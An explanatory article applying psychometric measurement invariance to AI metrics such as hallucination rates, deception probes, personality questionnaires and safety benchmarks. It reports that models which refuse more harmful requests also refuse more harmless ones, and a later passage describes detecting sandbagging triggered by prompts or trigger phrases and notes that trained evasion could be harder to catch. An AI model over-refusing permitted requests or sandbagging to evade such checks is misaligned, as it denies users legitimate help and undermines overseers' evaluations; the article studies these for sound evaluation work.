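# Measurement invariance for AI metrics: when behavioural and interpretability scores can be compared across models and domains

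## What comparing two models' scores assumes

A test has measurement invariance when examinees with the same level of whatever it measures have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. The idea comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes, where researchers use it to check, for example, that a depression questionnaire works the same way in two languages. The same question now arises for AI models because developers and evaluators compare them using metrics, which are rules that turn a model's outputs or internal activity into a number. A metric might measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, how faithfully its written reasoning reflects what it computes, or how often a detector attached to its internals raises an alarm. When two models get different numbers, the models may differ in the property being measured, or the metric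 may work differently on each.

A current example is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59%. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a rate of 4%. These rates naturally suggest that OpenAI's model makes things up about fifteen times as readily as Google's.

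### What the two percentages count

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' results page for the current version of the test, defines the rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. The rate therefore covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and this set differs from model to model.

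The sets differ a good deal in size. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 questions in the test. Argon answered 48% of them correctly, so its rate covers the remaining 1,560 or so. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy, between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (79%) and Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon (58%). Its rate therefore covers between 630 and 1,260 questions, which are presumably harder on average than Argon's.

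The ranking of the two models still holds, but the fifteenfold ratio between their rates is unreliable because each rate is measured on a different set of questions. Argon's 4% of 1,560 questions is about 60 wrong answers. Astra's 59% is about 370, even if it applies to only 630 questions. Over the same 3,000 questions, Astra therefore gave at least five times as many wrong answers as Argon, although it knew more of the right ones.

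The comparison is cleaner when two models have equal accuracy. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5, both now long superseded, each answered 39% of the questions correctly, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Both rates are calculated over the same number of missed questions, but not the same questions. Anyone with the individual answers could make the comparison cleaner still by calculating the rate only over questions that both models missed.

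The comparison also depends on effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. Each developer has its own scale. Astra ran at "max" and Argon ran at "high", which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes as the highest setting available for it. Both models were at the top of their own scales, but this need not mean they did equal amounts of reasoning. Effort can change scores a lot. On its broader Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 35 for Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort and 58 at max. The evidence that effort affects hallucination is weaker. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% at high effort in October, and the results page now shows 4% for it at medium. Effort is a plausible cause of the difference, but the two figures also come from different dates. If effort is the cause, changing Carbon's setting is enough to remove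 its apparent disadvantage against Argon.

Changing a test's questions can also affect models differently. In September, on the older version of the test, Argon's rate was 15% and that of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, was 51%. In October, Artificial Analysis removed saturated and public questions, added new ones and revised faulty ones. Argon's rate fell to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's was 50%. The new questions are the most likely reason for Argon's drop, though an unannounced change to the model or the grading could have had the same effect. The revision seems to have lowered Argon's rate and barely changed GPT-6 Astra's, which harms comparisons more than an eleven-point drop for every model would. Artificial Analysis noted that overall scores on the test stayed mostly in line with the old version.

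Differences of this size can decide a ranking. The Intelligence Index gives 5% of its weight to the share of failed questions on which a model did *not* hallucinate. In late October, Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 on the index by 59 to 58. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% and Claude Opus 5.5's was 50%, which gave Carbon an advantage of about two points.

### Traits, items and groups

In psychometrics, a *latent trait* is a property that researchers can't observe directly and infer from responses, such as arithmetic ability or a model's readiness to guess when it lacks the answer. An *item* is a single question, prompt or task. A *group* is a set of examinees or conditions whose scores someone wants to compare with another set's.

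When the examinees are models, a "person" is a model with a fixed version, effort setting and set of instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort therefore counts as a different examinee from GPT-6.2 Astra at max. Models can be grouped by family, developer or size class. Conditions can be grouped by subject domain or language, in which case the same model appears in every group, unlike a pupil who belongs to only one country.

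The hallucination rate is a behavioral metric because it depends only on what a model writes. An interpretability metric uses the model's internal activity. One common example is the score of an activation probe. An activation probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. A deception probe usually consists of a direction in activation space and a threshold, and it flags text whose activations lie further along that direction than the threshold.

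| | School test | AA-Omniscience | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinee | a pupil | a model in a fixed configuration | a model in a fixed configuration |
| Item | a sum | a factual question | a situation in which the model could deceive |
| Response | right or wrong | correct, partial, incorrect or not attempted | position along the probe's direction |
| Latent trait | arithmetic ability | readiness to guess when ignorant | tendency to deceive |
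| Group | countries | developers, or subject domains | model families, or kinds of text |

The last column omits a complication that doesn't arise with the school test. Two models generally have different activation spaces, so a researcher who wants probe scores from both usually has to train a separate probe for each. The comparison then involves two different measuring instruments as well as two different models.

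### From trait to score

Two simple models connect the trait to the scores. The first, the one-factor model, suits items with graded scores:

x = τ + λθ + ε

Here x is the score on an item, θ (theta) is the examinee's trait level, and ε (epsilon) is random error. By convention, θ is zero for an average examinee. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected score when θ is zero, and the loading λ (lambda) is how much the expected score rises with each unit of θ. If a task is graded from 0 to 100 and has an intercept of 30 and a loading of 10, the expected score is 30 for an average model and 40 for a model one unit above average.

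Items with only two outcomes need a curve that stays between 0 and 1. The two-parameter model of item response theory (IRT) supplies one:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the trait level at which an examinee has an even chance of passing. The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. Three invented items show the effect of each:

| Item | Trait −1 | Trait 0 | Trait +1 |
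|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| a = 1, b = 1 (harder) | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| a = 2, b = 0 (more discriminating) | 12% | 50% | 88% |

Raising an item's difficulty shifts its whole curve along the trait scale, so every examinee's chance of success falls. Raising its discrimination spreads examinees apart, which is why the gap between the weaker and the stronger model grows from 46 points on the first item to 76 on the third.

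For the hallucination rate, a model "passes" an item when it gives a wrong answer where it could have abstained, so an item's "difficulty" is how little the item tempts a model to guess. Suppose that all questions have a discrimination of 1 and are either tempting (b = −1), with a plausible answer readily available, or remote (b = 1), with none. A model with a trait level of 0 guesses on 73% of the tempting questions it doesn't answer correctly and 27% of the remote ones.

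Suppose two models both have this trait level, so they are equally ready to guess. The more knowledgeable model fails 300 questions, 200 tempting and 100 remote, which gives an expected hallucination rate of 58%. The other fails 500, 100 tempting and 400 remote, which gives an expected rate of 36%. Each question works identically for both models, so the 22-point gap comes entirely from averaging over different questions.

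This mix is hypothetical, and the stronger model could instead fail mostly on remote questions. Any mix of these items gives a rate between 27% and 73%, so they could not produce a gap as wide as 4% against 59%. But published rates often differ by 7 or 20 points, and a difference in the mix could create or hide a gap of that size.

### Meredith's definition

In the example every question behaved the same way for both models. Measurement invariance is the formal statement of that condition. The psychometrician William Meredith gave the standard definition in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (1993). In slightly simplified notation, a test is invariant across groups when, for every score x, trait level θ and group g,

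F(x | θ, g) = F(x | θ)

F is the probability distribution of the scores, and the bar means "given". The condition means that once an examinee's trait level is known, also knowing their group does not improve a prediction of their score. It applies to the whole distribution, so a test violates it if two groups at the same trait level have the same expected score but one group's scores vary more.

The definition rules out score differences between examinees who are equal on the trait. Groups can still have different averages. If one developer's models really guess more than another's, an invariant test will show it.

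Average scores alone cannot distinguish these two cases. In the earlier task, which had an intercept of 30 and a loading of 10, groups A and B average 40 and 30 if their mean trait levels are 1 and 0. They also average 40 and 30 if both have a mean trait level of 0 but the intercept is 40 for A and 30 for B. A has more of the trait in the first case, whereas in the second the task gives A higher scores at the same trait level. Distinguishing them requires several items and an analysis of how responses to those items relate to one another. Tests for configural, metric and scalar invariance do this in increasingly strict steps. A related method tests for differential item functioning, where a single item is easier for one group than for another at the same trait level.

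AA-Omniscience has at least two features that could break the condition. First, OpenAI's GPT-5 generated, filtered and revised the original questions, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the wording may suit models of the GPT-5 family better. Second, under the paper's instructions, the grading model counts a reply as not attempted if it says it doesn't know and then offers two possible names, but counts a reply consisting of one wrong name as incorrect. If two models are equally unsure and equally willing to suggest a name, but one habitually opens with a disclaimer, that model will have the lower hallucination rate.

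Whether this is a fault depends on which trait the test is meant to measure. If the trait is willingness to produce an unsupported name, the grading unfairly favors the model that habitually adds a disclaimer. If it is willingness to present an unsupported name as fact, the test should reward the disclaimer, and the difference between the models is real. Someone has to define the trait first, because no statistical procedure can choose between these definitions.

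### Reliability and validity

Psychometricians call a measurement *reliable* when repeating it gives nearly the same result, and *valid* when it reflects the property its users think it reflects.

The hallucination rate has some validity problems. It counts a sincere mistake, such as a false date that a model has learned and states with full confidence, the same as a bluff. It also misses lucky guesses, which count as correct answers. A low rate does not imply wide knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. The third-lowest rate on the results page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with 1.7 billion parameters, going by its name.

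Two metrics with the same name may also measure different traits. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed the figure to 2% the same afternoon, according to Fortune (2026). Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51% for the same model that month. OpenAI's figures and Artificial Analysis's are too far apart to be measurements of the same quantity.

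Reliability looks much better. Jackson and colleagues ran the original test ten times on a sample of models and found that each model's overall score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, had a standard deviation below 0.005. That figure probably refers to a scale from −1 to 1, so it would equal half a point on the published scale of −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis therefore runs each model once. The result concerns the overall score, but suppose the hallucination rate is just as steady.

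That steadiness would still not make one model's rate comparable with another's. In the one-factor model, averaging repeated tests shrinks the random error ε but doesn't change the intercept or the loading. If the grading rule takes ten points off the rate of a model that often adds disclaimers, it does so in every run, and averaging ten runs only makes the wrong comparison more precise.

A high correlation between two versions of a test also doesn't rule out a bias that both versions share. Across 86 models, overall scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1 correlate at 0.991, with an average difference of 0.2 points. Artificial Analysis calibrated the public set to match the private one, so some of that agreement is by design. A model also phrases its answers in similar ways on both sets, so any advantage it gets from its phrasing will raise both scores and leave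 the correlation high.

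## Whether a test has the same structure in every group (configural invariance)

The one-factor model assumes that every item on a test depends on the same single trait. Configural invariance is a more basic condition, which requires the test to have the same structure in every group, whatever that structure is. The number of traits must be the same, and the same items must depend on each trait. How strongly an item depends on a trait can still differ between groups.

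Suppose a refusal test has four prompts, two that ask for something harmful and two that only sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Suppose also that in model family A, a single trait, general reluctance, drives refusals of all four, while in family B, refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones are unrelated traits. A total refusal score describes family A well, but in family B it adds up two different things. A family B model that refuses both harmful prompts and answers both harmless ones gets the same total as one that does the opposite. It's therefore unclear what a difference between an A model's total and a B model's total would mean.

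### How confirmatory factor analysis tests it

Researchers can't see the traits, but different structures produce different correlations between items. With standardized scores, the correlation between two items that depend on one trait is the product of their loadings. If all loadings are 0.8, every pair of prompts in family A correlates at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In family B, the two harmful prompts correlate at 0.64, as do the two harmless ones, but a harmful prompt and a harmless one correlate at 0.

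In confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), the researcher specifies in advance which items depend on which trait and fixes all other loadings at zero. Software then finds the loadings that most closely reproduce the observed correlations. Exploratory factor analysis instead lets every item load on every factor (the statistical variable that represents a trait), and the researcher then interprets the result.

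To test configural invariance, the researcher fits the same pattern in every group but lets the loadings and intercepts differ between groups. In *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale*, for example, psychologists fitted the four-trait model of their questionnaire separately to data from 456 people in Poland and 441 in the United States before analyzing both countries together.

The software summarizes the remaining mismatch as a chi-square statistic. For a correct model, chi-square is on average about equal to the degrees of freedom, which here means the number of correlations minus the number of loadings. Two common fit measures use the excess of chi-square over the degrees of freedom. The comparative fit index (CFI) is the share of a baseline model's misfit that the model removes, where the baseline assumes that no items are related. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.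 The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is based on the excess divided by the degrees of freedom and the number of examinees. Lower is better, and 0 is a perfect fit.

Suppose that 201 models take a 16-item test. There are 120 correlations between the items and a one-factor model has 16 loadings, which leaves 104 degrees of freedom. If chi-square is 312 for this model and 2,200 for the baseline, the excesses are 312 − 104 = 208 and 2,200 − 120 = 2,080. This gives

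CFI = 1 − 208 / 2,080 = 0.90

RMSEA = √(208 / (104 × 200)) = 0.10

where 200 is the number of examinees minus one. Common cut-offs are a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06, so the one-factor model misses both. A comfortable pass looks like the one in *Psychometric properties and population norms of the Brief Symptom Inventory-18 (BSI-18)*, where a questionnaire on psychological distress reached a CFI of 0.988 and an RMSEA of 0.036 across German men and women.

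The cut-offs are conventions, and psychometricians disagree about them. The sociologist Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argued that researchers routinely accept configural models that fit badly. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports good fit for a configural model of men and women simulated by a language model, although the CFI of 0.954 only just passes its usual cut-off and the RMSEA of 0.083 clearly fails its own.

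If the configural model fails, there is little point in running the later tests. Metric invariance means that an item has the same loading on the same trait in each group. In the refusal example, a harmless prompt loads on general reluctance in family A and on over-refusal in family B, so equal loadings would be a coincidence. The later tests also add equality constraints to the configural model, and constraints can never reduce its chi-square. They can improve its RMSEA, because they add degrees of freedom, but they can't correct a wrong structure.

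### Questionnaires written for people

Most of the direct evidence on language models comes from questionnaires that psychologists designed for humans. In an early example, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 60-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long superseded. Each model answered as 100 different fictional people, who made up one group of examinees.

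The five-trait structure fitted none of the models. Its comparative fit index (CFI) ranged from 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the model and on whether the model could see its earlier answers. Sühr and colleagues had wanted to run a multi-group analysis next, but concluded that they couldn't, because the structure has to fit within each group first.

These numbers need some care, since simple personality structures don't fit people very well either. The human CFI for five traits was 0.71, on a different Big Five questionnaire. When the researchers modeled one trait at a time, GPT-4 (0.74 to 0.78) came close to humans (0.79). When they split each trait into three narrower parts, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion, the human CFI rose to 0.90, while GPT-4's fell to 0.55 at best. Adding a general tendency to agree with statements made the human fit acceptable or nearly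 acceptable, but the software couldn't find a solution for the language models.

The same data show why internal consistency is a poor substitute for a test of structure. When Llama 2 could see its earlier answers, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely a scale's items go together, was 0.94, which researchers usually consider excellent. But the five-trait CFI for those answers was only 0.32.

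Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, used a 44-item questionnaire about how students motivate themselves and organize their learning. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each simulated about 1,000 students. Studies of real students mostly support either four or five factors, and the researchers tested both structures on each language model's answers separately. Neither structure fitted the answers from any of the five adequately, and the comparative fit index (CFI) ranged from 0.71 to 0.83.

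An exploratory analysis suggests that the models didn't share some other structure either. If they had, they would have been comparable with one another, though not with people. The analysis found four factors for Gemini 2 Flash, five for Claude and Mistral Large, six for GPT-4o and seven for Llama 3.1 8B. The exact counts are uncertain because different criteria for choosing the number of factors disagreed, but the content of the factors differed too. Among the students Claude simulated, those who said they repeat facts over and over before a test scored high on test anxiety, whereas the questionnaire counts this habit as a learning strategy. As *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes, a broken factor structure isn't a formal test of invariance, but it strongly suggests that even the configural level may fail.

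For three of the five models, the reverse-worded items also failed to group with the rest of their scales. This problem is much more general. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 29 personality and risk-taking instruments to 56 models and compared the answers with those of large human samples. In this study, each model answered as itself and counted as one examinee.

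The test relies on pairs of opposite statements. Agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates neuroticism, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates its absence. On a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, a neurotic respondent without response bias might answer 4 and 2. A respondent with average neuroticism who leans one point toward agreement, regardless of the statement, would answer 4 and 4. Respondents' average answers to the two kinds of item should therefore correlate negatively if they differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in the bias.

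The correlations for the Big Five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the 56 models. Meyer and colleagues convert a correlation ρ into the share of variation that comes from bias with the formula (1 + ρ) / 2. For neuroticism, this gives (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9% in people and (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84% in models. Leaving out the five models that gave the same answer to every item only lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, were less biased than the open-weight ones but more biased than the average person. More capable models showed less bias, so newer ones may well be less biased.

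Whether this is a failure of configural invariance depends on whether the analyst includes the bias as a factor. With one trait per scale, as the usual scoring assumes, invariance clearly fails, because items that move in opposite directions in people move together in models. But Meyer and colleagues' equation contains two sources of variation, trait and bias, and they use it for both populations. Under that structure, people and models differ only in how much each source varies, which measurement invariance allows. Including the bias is useful in practice because it cancels out of the trait score in a scale with equal numbers of forward and reverse items. However, this recovers little trait variation if the trait accounts for only 10% to 19% of the variation between models.

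The wording of human questionnaires could be part of the problem, since statements about going to parties hardly apply to a chatbot. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote items about behavior that does vary between language models, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras found five factors in the pooled answers of 25 models from 17 developers. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, 90% to 100% of the items stayed on their original factor, though the verbosity factor changed a good deal without OpenAI's four models. The CFI was at best 0.65, so the factors, though mostly stable, don't describe the answers very precisely. Self-descriptions also correlated only weakly with human ratings of the same models' behavior, averaging 0.09 across the five factors.

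### When the verdict depends on the prompt

A "digital twin" is a language model that answers as a particular person, based on that person's earlier survey answers. Researchers have both the person's responses and the twin's, so they can compare the two directly. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used this comparison to test configural invariance between people and their twins.

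Zhang and Ma avoided CFA because twins' answers vary less than people's, and they expected this alone to make the stricter invariance tests fail. They instead drew a network in which each item is a point and each link is the correlation between two items after controlling for all the others. Items that measure the same trait should form a cluster, so configural invariance means that the same clusters appear in both groups.

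On a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, whether the twins matched the human clusters depended on the model and on what the prompt said about the person. Zhang and Ma tried seven kinds of input, from demographic details alone to a full set of survey answers. Twins from Gemma-4-31B-it matched with all seven, those from gpt-oss-120b with four, those from DeepSeek V4-Flash with three and those from Qwen 3.5 Plus with one. Most of the remaining comparisons passed partially, meaning that the clusters agreed only after some items were removed. Qwen's twins failed when the prompt contained only the person's answers to decision-making tasks, and the analysis had to drop every item on agreeableness.

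More information didn't always help. On a second personality questionnaire, gpt-oss-120b's twins failed with the fullest input, while every other comparison passed partially. The human answers to that questionnaire didn't form five clean clusters either, so it was a less reliable standard. A partial pass only justifies comparisons on the items that are left.

The structure of Qwen's answers changed with the prompt, although the weights and the questionnaire stayed the same. This is a good reason to count a model's instructions as part of the examinee.

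### What eight safety benchmarks measure

Questionnaires rely on models' descriptions of themselves, but safety evaluations mostly measure what models do. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the largest factor analysis of such evaluations in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute. They collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. For each benchmark, they fitted the two-parameter IRT model and estimated every model's trait level. They ran an exploratory factor analysis on these eight trait levels, using the 134 models with complete scores.

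A single "safety" factor fitted badly (RMSEA = 0.32) and explained 47% of the variance between models. Two factors explained 69% (CFI = 0.88) and three explained 77% (CFI = 0.97). The researchers chose the three-factor solution.

- *Refusal strictness* covers three benchmarks of harmful requests (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB) and, with the opposite sign, OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful.
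- *Truthfulness* covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. It is practically unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- *Contextual harm* covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC. It correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

The opposite sign of OR-Bench-Hard matters most to anyone who averages safety scores. Its trait levels correlate with those of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench at −0.67 to −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. This resembles Meyer and colleagues' finding. A model should refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, just as a calm person should reject one statement and accept its opposite, but models differ mainly in how much they refuse regardless of the prompt.

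Averaging the benchmarks as they stand cancels part of this shared tendency. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed this by using only 25 items to predict how models rank on the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The predicted ranking correlated with the ranking on the full benchmarks at 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that all three benchmarks measured refusal, the correlation rose to 0.96. The average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed is a coherent measure of strictness, though a high value isn't necessarily good.

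The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker than the evidence against a single factor. The RMSEA never reached the usual cut-off, and an analysis of the individual items favored two factors on one criterion and supported a third on another. The researchers treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. The contextual harm factor may also partly reflect the scoring method. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by string matching, a search for set phrases in the reply. Their scores could be related partly because, for example, certain models phrase refusals in ways that the search misses.

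### Pooled and separate structures

All 134 models went into one analysis, which shows how many traits the benchmarks measure across the whole pool, but not whether the structure is the same for, say, Qwen and Llama models. Checking that requires fitting the structure separately in each group.

Pooled data can show a structure that doesn't exist within any of the groups. Suppose that models in one family refuse on average 90% of harmful prompts and 40% of harmless ones, and models in another refuse 60% and 10%. Within each family, the two rates vary from model to model with a standard deviation of 5 points and are uncorrelated. If a researcher pools equal numbers of models from both families, the rates correlate at 0.90. The researcher would find one strong refusal trait, but all of the correlation comes from the difference between the families' averages.

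Some of the correlation between refusing harmful and harmless prompts in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data could arise in this way, if developers differ in how cautious they make their models. Calculating the correlation within each large family would be a fairly easy way to check. Alibaba has the most models in the collection, with 36. If all of them had usable scores, and HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard correlated at −0.7 among them, the 95% confidence interval would be wide but clearly negative, from about −0.84 to −0.48. Fitting all three factors within a family would take far more models than most developers have released.

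Work on capability benchmarks has the same limit. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) pooled 156 models and found that one general factor accounted for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks. *CogBattery* (2026), a set of cognitive tasks, reports two dimensions both for 54 individual models and for the averages of their 23 families. The main dimension also rises with model size within families, so it doesn't only reflect differences between developers. But neither result shows that each family has the same two dimensions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compares groups of questions rather than groups of models, so it calls its main test an analogue of measurement invariance.

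| Study | Examinees | Structure fitted to |
|---|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues | simulated people | each of three models separately |
| Vogelsmeier and colleagues | simulated students | each of five models separately |
| Zhang and Ma | people and their digital twins | people and each kind of twin, then compared |
| *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* | simulated men and women | both genders, in a formal multi-group CFA |
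| Meyer and colleagues | 56 models, and people | no CFA; correlations in all models pooled, and in people |
| Contreras | 25 models | all models pooled, then without each developer |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 models | all models pooled |
| *CogBattery* | 54 models | all models pooled, and family averages |

The studies that fit separate structures use simulated people as examinees, while those that use models as examinees pool them. None fits a separate structure to each of several model families answering as themselves, which comparing refusal scores between developers would require. Contreras comes closest, but leaving a family out mostly tests whether the remaining families still show the same structure, so a small family with a quite different structure could go unnoticed.

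### Checking one model against the pool

Even without separate structures, we can check how well the pooled model describes a particular examinee, which psychometricians call person-fit. The IRT model predicts that an examinee will mostly pass easy items and fail hard ones. Take an AI model with a trait level of 0 and two items with a discrimination of 1, an easy one (b = −2) and a hard one (b = 2). The AI model has an 88% chance of passing the easy item and a 12% chance of passing the hard one. The chance that it passes only the easy item is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 78%, and the chance that it passes only the hard one is 0.12 × 0.12, or about 1.4%. Both patterns give a score of one out of two, but the second is about 55 times less likely. The person-fit statistic l_z adds up this kind of evidence over a whole test, and a very low value means that the examinee's answers don't follow the shared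 pattern.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used it to look for sandbagging, here meaning that a model behaves differently because it is being tested. They told models to be as cautious as possible on all 196 HarmBench items, only in the harm category where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of 171 normal models. At that threshold, it flagged 90% of the runs with extra caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger, but only 35% of those with extra caution on every item.

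For the last kind, they needed the model's earlier trait level for comparison. General caution raised the estimated trait by a median of 1.69 units, and a 40-item retest caught 84% of these runs. Together the two checks caught 94% to 97% of all three kinds. However, the models were only following a prompt, and a model trained to evade such checks could be harder to catch.

Person-fit could also serve as a rough check on structure across families. If most of the flagged normal models came from one developer, the pooled model would probably be wrong for that developer's models. But a lack of such clustering wouldn't show that the pooled model is right for every family, as the runs with general caution illustrate. When every item shifts by a similar amount, the answers still follow the expected order from easy to hard, and the model looks as if it had more of the trait. Person-fit would also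 miss a grading rule that gave one family a few extra points on every item, and such a rule would leave the factor structure intact.

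## Whether scores share a unit and a zero point (metric and scalar invariance)

In the one-factor equation x = τ + λθ + ε, configural invariance lets each item's loading λ and intercept τ differ between groups. Metric invariance requires each item to have the same loading in every group. Scalar invariance requires each item to have the same intercept as well.

Equal loadings give the groups a common unit, and equal intercepts add a common zero point. Celsius and Kelvin, for example, share a unit but not a zero point, so a rise of 10 degrees is the same change in temperature on both scales, but a reading of 300 is a different temperature on each.

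### Two worked examples

Consider a task that grades refusals from 0 to 1, and ignore random error. The task has a loading of 0.10 in two model families, but its intercept is 0.20 in family A and 0.30 in family B. Two models with a trait level of 2, one from each family, get different scores:

Family A: 0.20 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.40

Family B: 0.30 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.50

The models are equally inclined to refuse, and the whole gap between their scores comes from the intercepts. A family A model would need a trait level of 3 to score 0.50.

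Changes are still comparable in this example, because metric invariance holds. If fine-tuning lowers a model's trait level from 2 to 1, its score falls by 0.10 in either family. An evaluator can therefore ask which family changed more, or whether refusal rises more steeply with model size in one family than the other. Psychologists checked metric invariance for this reason in *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, which compares how job resources relate to strain in different societies. But the evaluator can't compare the families' average scores, because these would differ by 0.10 even if the families had the same average trait level.

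Now let both intercepts be 0.20, with a loading of 0.10 in family A and 0.05 in family B. A family B model with a trait level of 3 scores 0.20 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.35. A family A model with a trait level of 2 scores 0.40, so the model with less of the trait gets the higher score.

No fixed correction can repair this, because the score gap between models with equal traits grows with the trait level, from 0 at a level of 0 to 0.10 at 2 and 0.20 at 4. Changes in score aren't comparable either. Fine-tuning that lowers the trait by one unit lowers the score by 0.10 in family A and 0.05 in family B, so it looks half as effective in family B.

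Scalar invariance requires equal loadings and intercepts, so equal traits give equal expected scores. In item response theory, an unequal intercept corresponds to uniform differential item functioning (DIF) and an unequal loading to non-uniform DIF. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) treats invariance as necessary for comparing populations, though some researchers dispute this.

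### Why a test needs several items

A single item can't reveal either problem, as family B's equation from the first example shows:

0.30 + 0.10θ = 0.20 + 0.10(θ + 1)

A higher intercept looks the same as one more unit of the trait θ. A loading halved from 0.10 to 0.05 looks the same as a family whose models differ half as much in θ, because 0.05θ = 0.10 × θ/2.

A latent trait has no natural unit or zero, so the software has to choose them. It usually sets the trait's mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in one group, then uses the items to estimate both values in the other groups. The test for scalar invariance checks whether the items all give the same estimate of the difference between the groups.

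Even scalar invariance can't rule out a bias that all the items share. If a grading rule adds 0.10 to family B's score on every item, and every item has a loading of 0.10, the effect is identical to a one-unit increase in family B's trait level. The software will report scalar invariance and a higher average trait level for family B. If the rule adds points only on some items, such as those where models tend to include disclaimers, a trait difference can't fully explain the pattern, and the test may detect the bias.

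Simulations support this. In *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*, Chen (2007) found that as the share of biased items rose, the change in model fit moved steadily in one direction when the biases were mixed, but not when they were uniform. A small change in fit can therefore mean either that few items are biased or that most are biased in the same way.

### The testing sequence

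Researchers usually test the levels in order, using confirmatory factor analysis on all groups at once.

1. They fit the configural model, which leaves loadings and intercepts free. If it fits badly, they stop.
2. They force each item's loading to be equal across groups and check how much worse the model fits. If it fits about as well, metric invariance holds.
3. They force the intercepts to be equal as well, while letting the average trait level differ between groups. If the fit again hardly worsens, scalar invariance holds.
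4. Some researchers also force the error variances to be equal, which is called strict invariance.

It is hard to decide how much worse the fit can get before invariance should be rejected. A significance test on the rise in chi-square is too strict in large samples, because chi-square grows with the number of examinees and even a trivial difference fails. Checking only whether the final model fits well can be too lenient. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, compared results on a 1999 mathematics test for all 21 pairs of seven countries. The chi-square test rejected equal intercepts for every pair, while a rule that accepts any model with a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least 0.90 would have passed 19.

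Wu and colleagues preferred a rule that Cheung and Rensvold proposed in 2002 after simulating 20 fit measures. Under this rule, researchers accept the stricter model if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01. All 21 pairs then had the same structure, 19 had equal loadings and only 7 had equal intercepts. Wu and colleagues had classed all seven in advance as culturally similar pairs, such as Australia and Canada.

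Researchers have often skipped the intercept test, the step that failed most here. Wu and colleagues cite a review from 2000 in which 99% of invariance studies in applied psychology tested loadings and only 12% tested intercepts.

Many studies now add limits for other fit measures. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* uses a typical set:

| Fit measure | Largest change when loadings become equal | Largest change when intercepts become equal |
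|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| RMSEA | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| SRMR | 0.030 | 0.010 |

RMSEA is the root mean square error of approximation from the configural test. SRMR, the standardized root mean square residual, is the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model predicts.

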